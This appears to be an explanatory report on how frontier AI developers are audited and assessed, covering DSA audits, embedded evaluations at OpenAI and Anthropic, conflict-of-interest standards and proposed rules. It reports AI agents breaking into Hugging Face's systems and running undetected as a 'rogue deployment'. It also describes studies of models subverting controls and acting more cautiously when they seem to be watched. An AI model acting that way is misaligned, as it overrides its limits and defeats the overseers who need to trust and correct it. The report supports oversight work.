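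The regulation permits the auditor to test the model properly. The auditor could put a fixed set of questions about elections, medicines or self-harm to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI introduces a safeguard, in several EU languages, and have people check a sample of the grades. The regulation also requires samples to reflect relevant changes to the service during the audited period. ChatGPT's underlying model may change several times a year, so the auditor would need to repeat the test after each major change.

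But an auditor without reasonable doubts could skip such a test and reach a positive verdict by reading OpenAI's risk assessment and interviewing staff. The verdict would then give no information about how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers. Approved outside researchers may be able to fill part of this gap, because the designation also lets them request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks. Other chatbots have no such duties unless the Commission designates them too, so in 2028 there may be no DSA audit of a rival chatbot to compare with ChatGPT's.

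## Voluntary outside assessments of frontier AI developers

A DSA auditor can demand a company's data and interview its staff. Organisations that want to assess the leading AI developers' newest models usually have to negotiate for access, and each company decides how much to give. In 2026 several companies gave much more access than before and let the assessors publish some of the terms. Readers can now compare what each company allowed its assessors to do, but they can rarely compare the findings.

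### From testing models to working inside companies

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI models could cause serious harm by acting on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. Twelve, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, had the developer's cooperation. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR could inspect the internals of those models but had no help from their developers, so even one assessor's reports can rest on different kinds of evidence.

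For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some non-public information, such as how the companies used those models themselves. A main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements.

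That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving such access to METR and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

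The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Then, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

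### The terms of five assessments

The assessments at OpenAI are only beginning, but two of the assessors have described their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these assessments with three finished ones.

| Assessment | Time and people | Question | What the assessors could use |
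|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies (Frontier Risk Report) | February to March 2026 | Could AI agents inside the companies escape human control? | The most capable internal models and some non-public information |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (incident inquiry) | Six days, three people | Seven agreed questions about one incident | Records of the incident, but not the main model involved |
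| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks, a small team | Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Performance data, figures on computing and staff, employee surveys, about 15 interviews |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Do models try to subvert the controls on them? | Selected models and training data, monitoring records, pre-approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts |

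The company had to agree to the assessor in every case. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but it would also let a company keep out a known critic.

Payment plays a smaller role in these assessments than in the DSA audits, where the company pays its auditor. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce accepts none for its pilot, but the companies do supply computing power. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the OpenAI credits used in the incident inquiry were worth an estimated $400,000.

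If Apollo's six people all work full time, they have roughly 500 working days in total over four months, compared with 18 for the three investigators of the incident.

**Access to staff** has caused the most argument. Amodei's and Altman's promises suggested that assessors would work much as employees do, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

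OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. But an employee who has noticed a problem is unlikely to raise it for the first time in front of the company.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with nothing. He also worries that auditors who have a desk and a badge and go to the Friday staff drinks become friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise the company.

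METR conducted interviews at Anthropic, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. Most of the work, which began in August, took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the assessment isn't a fair test of that promise.

Control over publication also varies. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers what evidence is missing, but another auditor can't check the reasoning that relies on it.

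Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, according to Apollo's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can't publish any results about that model, so the public will learn least about the models that outsiders can't test themselves.

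OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported this in September as one of seven principles. The delay benefits users, but the published failure rate may then be for a version that no longer exists. The assessor should name the version it tested and, ideally, test the repaired one as well.

Working inside a company could affect an assessor's results. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. An embedded assessor using an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than an outsider would. Running some of the same prompts from an ordinary customer's account would help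 detect this.

### Six days at OpenAI

Goyal and colleagues describe the incident inquiry as the only external investigation of the breach. It had the tightest limits of the five. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices on questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't rerun the situation to see whether the behaviour would recur and had to work from what the agents had left behind.

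The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, or nearly 4,000 for each investigator to read each day. Nobody can read that fast, so the investigators used AI to analyse the records, and warned that relying on it could weaken the investigation. OpenAI credits suggest that the AI came from the company under investigation, in which case it may miss the same signs in the records that the company's own monitoring missed. To estimate how much the first analysis overlooked, people could read a random sample of the records, or a rival company's model could analyse them again.

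In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) considered the limits on the investigation more frightening than the incident. But the investigation published facts that were embarrassing to OpenAI, including several missed chances to notice the agents' activity, the earliest in late May. A short investigation can uncover such facts, but a lack of findings on a subject is much weaker evidence, especially if the subject was not among the seven questions.

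### The open letter on embedded evaluators

On 18 September, shortly after Amodei's and Altman's promises, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run organisations that do outside evaluation, such as Transluce, so they have an interest in companies using more of it.

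The letter recommends that evaluators have full editorial control, be neither owned nor governed by a frontier AI company, and have no other significant business with one. Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise and encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects interests such as security and personal privacy. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

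OpenAI's pilots meet some of these conditions. The company chose four organisations, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the board's safety committee. METR and Transluce are stricter about payment than the letter, which rules out only payments that depend on the findings. But the pilots offer access only to pre-approved staff and selected documents, far less than a senior employee would have. They also ban publishing anything about internal models, which is more restrictive than a time-limited redaction. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, seems about right to welcome the pilots as a voluntary step with credible partners while insisting that they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

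### AEF-1 and its checklist

The letter gives AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard covers independence, access and transparency. Evaluators use it to report the conditions they worked under, partly by answering a checklist of questions, but it doesn't tell them which tests to run.

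To keep evaluators independent, AEF-1 requires that the company under test not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

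METR included the checklist in its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its pilot at OpenAI. The letter also lists Transluce's evaluation of how chatbots respond to users with mental-health problems as an early use. Because the questions are the same each time, readers can compare the conditions the assessors worked under, even when the findings are not comparable.

### Recent jobs, rivals' stakes and the next invitation

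The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 misses many of the conflicts that matter. In Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he sets its wording beside actual evaluations. The main points are these:

| Possible conflict | What AEF-1 asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A recent or future job | Whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time | An evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic |
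| A rival's stake | That the company under test doesn't control the evaluator, and that the evaluator discloses competitors' stakes | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI |
| Hope of being invited back | No specific checklist question | Transluce hopes for broader access to OpenAI in 2027 |

(The last example is not from Bak-Coleman, but it follows from Transluce's published terms.)

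His criticism about recent employment is hard to rebut. METR could truthfully record that nobody on the team worked for Anthropic, although one member was considering it. The checklist also missed a former OpenAI employee credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. One co-author of Transluce's mental-health evaluation, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card, the company's safety report on the model. Scientific journals often set a period for such ties. *PNAS*, for instance, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. AEF-1 could adopt a similar rule by adding one question.

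AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers all these cases. METR apparently disclosed the job discussions itself, since Bak-Coleman links to its published disclosures as his source. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also address conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But a general duty lets each evaluator decide which conflicts are relevant, so checklists that look the same can reflect different disclosure standards.

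A strict ban on former employees would make audit teams harder to staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, and many people with that experience got it at the companies being audited. In most cases, it would probably be enough to require auditors to disclose past employment and bar them from auditing a former employer.

Anthropic's April 2025 investment in Goodfire shows why independence from the company under test is not sufficient. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Goodfire also has unusually close ties to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, but Mowshowitz thinks its pilot still resembles contract work because the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. A reader might suspect Goodfire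 of being too kind or too harsh to OpenAI, though nobody has shown that it is either.

An evaluator's interest in future access is the hardest conflict of interest to remove. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI is still deciding what to offer next. The open letter's proposals include protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if the findings are unfavorable. They don't expressly protect an evaluator from a developer that declines to grant access again, and probably no checklist can prevent this while access is voluntary.

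As one safeguard, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If assessors of every company did the same, readers could see whether access shrank after a critical report.

Bak-Coleman's objections go beyond AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the Forum's twelve member organisations as closely tied, through staff and donors, to one another and to the AI industry. For example, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR had been a founding adviser to Transluce. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which led to his second article.

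He doesn't show that these ties changed a finding, and METR has published several findings that were probably unwelcome to its hosts. But if METR and Transluce both reassured the public about OpenAI's models, their shared staff and donors would make their agreement somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected assessors, just as two graders trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes.

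### Whether companies respond

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines what happened after outsiders reported problems. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these findings as adverse, tied to an identifiable model or developer, and possibly a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

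They then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company had documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

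The 86% may include problems that companies did not ignore. A company would count as not responding if it fixed a fault without mentioning the outside report, or if it had already found the fault and was working on it. The 179 findings also don't reflect independent decisions, because a company that never credits outsiders in public would count as not responding to any finding about its models. Measuring how many hazards remain would require repeating the original tests on current models.

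The result is still damaging, because the public has no other way to tell whether a company acted. DSA audits do better on this point. When X refused to add a label for commercial posts, it had to explain why in public. Stephen Casper, who wrote the Belfer study with three others, also led the 2024 paper arguing for deeper access and signed the Forum's letter, so he is hardly neutral about voluntary oversight. The study discloses enough about its coding rules for a sceptic to recode the same findings more generously.

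### Which assessments can stand side by side

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports about its own models, and METR has reviewed the section on automated research in two editions, which is the nearest thing to a repeat measurement. METR (2026) wrote that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August edition that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

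The assessor, company and subject were the same both times, which is not true of most pairs of AI audits. But one statement is about the quality of an argument and the other is about the level of risk. METR also had a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data from its 11-week assessment. Its view could therefore have changed because of a better report, different models or deeper access. If METR had also recorded what it would have concluded from the public version alone, readers could have separated the effect of access from the other factors.

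The Frontier Risk Report has the best design for comparing developers, because one assessor examined four of them in the same period. But its main conclusion is about AI companies in general and doesn't rank them. A ranking would also need evidence that the four gave the assessor similar models and information.

METR estimates that Anthropic appears to be improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Two competent assessors with the same data could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of more than two. To compare Anthropic with OpenAI or Google, assessors would first have to agree on the benchmarks and the analysis. They could start from METR's published proposals for assessing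 alignment, control and research acceleration at any developer.

OpenAI's four pilots have the opposite design, with one company and several assessors. Each assessor has a different subject, so they don't check one another's findings. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest recent run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while Transluce reviews the company's tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's work from those that apply independent methods and those that add expertise the developer lacks. Transluce's review is mostly the first kind, Apollo's the second and Goodfire's the third. A favourable result from one assessor is weak evidence of what another would find.

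Adding some overlap would take little work. OpenAI could give METR, Apollo and Transluce the same few hundred transcripts and ask each to mark those that show deception, without seeing the others' answers. Their rate of agreement would show how much a finding depends on who makes it. This exercise would also fit the letter's request that evaluators share how their conclusions differ.

Companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about it. Cotra was one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, but writes in a personal capacity.

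Apollo's pilot is a partial exception. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert controls on them, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Anthropic, Google and Meta could make the same claims about their own models, but assessors would first have to settle details such as how strong the tests must be and what share of such reasoning a monitor has to catch.

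## Rules for auditors: what other industries show and what is proposed for AI

Accountants, product-testing laboratories and security testers have all had to decide how strong a test must be and what counts as passing. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from these fields but don't recommend copying them in every respect. Their caution is sensible because an AI system may change after it is tested or detect that it is being audited, problems that don't arise with household appliances or balance sheets. Still, these industries have had decades to learn which rules make auditors' results comparable, and some of their failures look easy to repeat with AI.

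### Accounts, toasters and break-ins

**Financial audits** depend on two sets of rules. Accounting rules specify how companies calculate figures such as profit, and auditing standards specify how auditors check them. An investor can compare two companies' profits mainly because of the accounting rules. The audit adds confidence that each company followed them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest treating a system card as the AI equivalent of a financial statement. But developers have no accounting rules for system cards, so better auditing standards alone would not make the cards comparable. If one developer reports harmful answers per single try and another reports them per hundred tries, auditors could correctly confirm both figures and readers still couldn't compare them.

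Financial auditing also shows how an auditor can lose its independence. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so it had a strong financial reason not to upset its client. The United States then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work, and its inspectors have repeatedly found lax attention to detail and box-ticking. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of catching deliberate deception, yet the public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud.

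**Product testing** gets comparable results by prescribing the test. Organisations such as UL, an American safety-testing company, have written standards for tens of thousands of product types, and outside bodies accredit laboratories after checking their competence. In the EU, manufacturers can declare many products safe themselves, using tests against common standards, but an accredited outside body must review high-risk ones. Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare results. The national institutes' joint exercises are the closest equivalent in AI.

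A prescribed test can still measure the wrong thing. In 2008 a Chinese company sold baby formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical, and thousands of babies went to hospital. The usual test for protein measured nitrogen, and melamine is rich in nitrogen, so watered-down milk with melamine added could pass. Many laboratories could have run the test correctly and all gotten the same misleading result. A safety benchmark that counts refusals can measure the wrong thing in a similar way.

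**Penetration testers** try to break into a company's computer systems with its permission. Their standards cover matters such as the rules of engagement, but the results still depend heavily on the testers' skill. An easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but a failed attempt is much harder to interpret because a better-funded attacker might have succeeded. Two clean reports may therefore reflect the testers' skill as much as the companies' security.

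Measuring a moderation classifier's error rates on labelled posts is close to product testing, so a prescribed test could work well. Trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards, or rewording a hateful post until a classifier lets it through, is closer to penetration testing. For this kind of testing, a standard can make auditors' effort comparable, for example by specifying the number of tries and the tools, but probably not their results.

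### New York City fixed the metric

New York City has tried prescribing the measurement for one kind of AI audit. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use software to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. They must have an independent auditor check the software for bias, no more than a year before they use it, and publish a summary. The city's rules specify the calculation:

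impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the group selected most often

If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75 (30% divided by 40%). If the software gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Two auditors with the same data should get the same answer, which most AI audits can't offer.

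But there were very few audits to compare. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The 373 employers for which they found no audit hadn't necessarily broken the law. Each employer decides whether its software plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered, so an outsider can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law.

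The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible agency relied mostly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The two reviewers disagreed about who was complying even though the formula was fixed.

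The formula can also produce a correct figure that understates the gap that matters to applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. The published impact ratio, calculated at the median, would be 0.79. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is about 0.54. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so a reader can compare 0.79 with another employer's figure but can't call it a pass or a failure.

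### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level is defined by the audit's length, depth of access and methods. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

**AAL-1, limited assurance**, examines one system, takes a few weeks to a few months, and costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor queries several versions of the model, sees its written reasoning and word probabilities, and can switch some safety filters on and off. The company also provides a few internal documents and some interviews with key staff. An auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The reader has to trust most of what the company told the auditor, including that the tested version is the one customers use, and accept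 that more skilled testers might have got the model to do more.

**AAL-2, moderate assurance**, takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and also covers the company's practices. The auditor can remove all the safeguards, see samples of training data and logs, and interview staff in several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model matches the deployed one. This can reveal that the company was careless or published only its best results. The reader still has to trust that the samples were representative and that the company was not actively deceiving the auditor.

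**AAL-3, high assurance**, is an audit lasting several years in which auditors have full access to every model and may examine any concern. They monitor the company continuously and account for its computing power, which should reveal any large training run it has not disclosed. Someone other than the company pays them. The reader has to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, and a very sophisticated deception could still succeed.

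**AAL-4, very high assurance**, should hold up even against a company or country with the resources and motivation to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, use logs that reveal tampering, and take apart samples of the hardware. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Readers of the audit only have to trust that nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or a previously unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

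In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible. They thought that with large investments, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, at a cost of several million dollars a year each. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The levels would help a reader compare two clean reports, because an AAL-2 audit rules out more than an AAL-1 audit. But they don't specify which test to run, so two AAL-1 auditors could use different prompts and graders and get results that aren't comparable. Real assessments also fall between levels. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo can speak only to pre-approved staff.

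High assurance and comparability are also different goals. Hartmann and colleagues audited five hate-speech detection services without inside information, so their audit would not reach AAL-1, but anyone with the same four datasets could have run much the same test on a sixth service. METR saw far more inside information at Anthropic, but nobody can repeat that assessment at Google without Google's cooperation.

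### Which rules bind

Outside the EU's yearly audits of large platforms, very little law requires AI developers to have an independent audit. These are the main rules and proposals:

| Rule | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator checks whether safety controls work | No |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and disclose their use of outside evaluators | Yes, but it doesn't require an audit |
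| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties to publish and report | Yes, from January 2027, but it doesn't require an audit |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, with duties that vary by the developer's size | No, it is a bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce systemic risks | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators test those models, with exceptions | Only for companies that choose to sign, as a way to show they comply with the Act |
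| ISO/IEC standards | Management systems, certification bodies, trust-and-safety practices | No, unless a law or contract requires them |

**The White House accord** has the most prominent signatories. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Financial companies use a similar arrangement. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

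Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. For now, a company that hired a weak auditor, or none, would violate the accord but would not be doing anything illegal.

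US state laws focus on what companies publish. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and a developer that uses none can comply by saying so. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) lists Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 among recent laws making evaluation central to AI governance. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards. An auditor may therefore have little to check a company against except the company's own policy, a problem that weakened the DSA audits.

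**The FRONTIER Act** would go further by setting uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments, partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it with bipartisan support on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI has endorsed the audit requirement, CBS News reported in September in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

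Drawing on accounting, Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill would bring auditors in too late. He wants records made at the time of each decision, as well as truly independent verification. The inquiry into OpenAI's escaped agents supports his call for such records, because the investigators depended on the messages and files the agents left behind.

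The safety chapter of the EU code of practice covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a system centred on assessing risks before a model reaches the market. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find a suitable evaluator. Because of the second exception, a strict definition of "qualified" could leave a model with no outside evaluation.

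The European Commission's AI Office is working on that definition. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduced a report on the workshop in October. The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence, though its views may still change. It would make sense to publish the two scores separately, because a single total could be the same for a highly qualified evaluator with close ties to the developer and an independent one with little experience.

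The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish two standards for certifying how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to control its risks. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to that standard. Both make certification more consistent, but a certified company can still have an unsafe chatbot, because the certificate covers the management system rather than the model's answers.

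For moderation, ISO/IEC 25389 (2025) adopts a framework from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group. The standard covers practices in product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. An auditor could use it to check whether a website reviews its moderation rules and handles appeals. It does not set a test for classifiers, so a buyer could not use it to compare two products' false positive rates.

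### The case for standards now

The accord leaves open who may do an assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of vastly different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on audit quality. Schellman, which Desai runs, sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules, but the accord does have this gap. An assessor could help to design a company's safety controls and then audit them, much as Arthur Andersen audited work it had helped to design.

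Accreditation would address auditors' competence, but companies would still choose and pay their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes a federal clearinghouse. It would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could no longer reward a lenient firm with more work. This might matter, since X received milder verdicts after it switched auditors from FTI to BDO.

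A developer that expects a bad result can decline to opt in to the plan, so the clearinghouse might mostly audit companies that expect to do well. The plan also relies on government oversight of the auditors, although its designers worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. Brundage and colleagues would reduce the risk of partisan influence by letting several governments appoint and remove members of the board that oversees auditors.

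The paper also proposes tiered accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they would be helping to design the system that oversees their own work. But the Enron case suggests that delaying oversight is also risky, since the PCAOB was created only after the scandal.

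Manheim and colleagues give a different reason for a standards board. They think writing more AI audit standards without one could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and companies could ignore them. A permanent board could keep updating the methods as AI changes, which also addresses part of the case for flexibility.

### The case for flexibility

A standard could lock in bad tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement about the key risks. If the rules had required auditors to use the automatic judge from the second joint exercise, their results would have been consistent, but every auditor would have missed about half of one model's unacceptable answers in Japanese.

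Standards also tend to take years to update, while AI changes within months. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, most outside assessors had little more access than the public, and access comparable to an employee's was only an aspiration. By October, Anthropic had started offering METR close to that level of access. A standard based on what most assessors had in January would already be limiting auditors. Developers can also train their models to pass any fixed test.

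Developers can also argue that they understand their systems best and are still working out what a useful assessment looks like. Their agreement to develop standards together is consistent with that view, but not all of them want to avoid binding rules, since OpenAI supports mandatory audits. Some smaller companies might not be able to afford even the cheapest AAL-1 audit.

Aviation shows the danger of leaving too much to developers. US regulators had let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were meant to represent the regulator's interests, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. This is strong evidence against self-certification under commercial pressure, but it is little help in deciding whether independent auditors should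 all use the same test.

### Evidence on the dispute

The DSA audits show that a common template and set of verdicts are not enough to make audits comparable. FTI and BDO used both, and their verdicts on X agreed no better than chance. New York's experience shows that a common formula isn't enough either if companies can decide that the rule doesn't apply to them and nobody checks. Neither case tested common criteria with accredited auditors and serious enforcement, so advocates of standards can fairly reply that nobody has tried that combination.

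The experiments with AI models support flexible rules for some tests more than others. ARC-AGI-3 scores depended heavily on the harness, and automatic judges of AI agents often disagreed with people, so it seems too early to prescribe one method for testing agents. But how to calculate a classifier's error rates has been settled for decades. A standards body could already require auditors to report both rates at the classifier's normal threshold, even while researchers disagree about which posts count as hateful.

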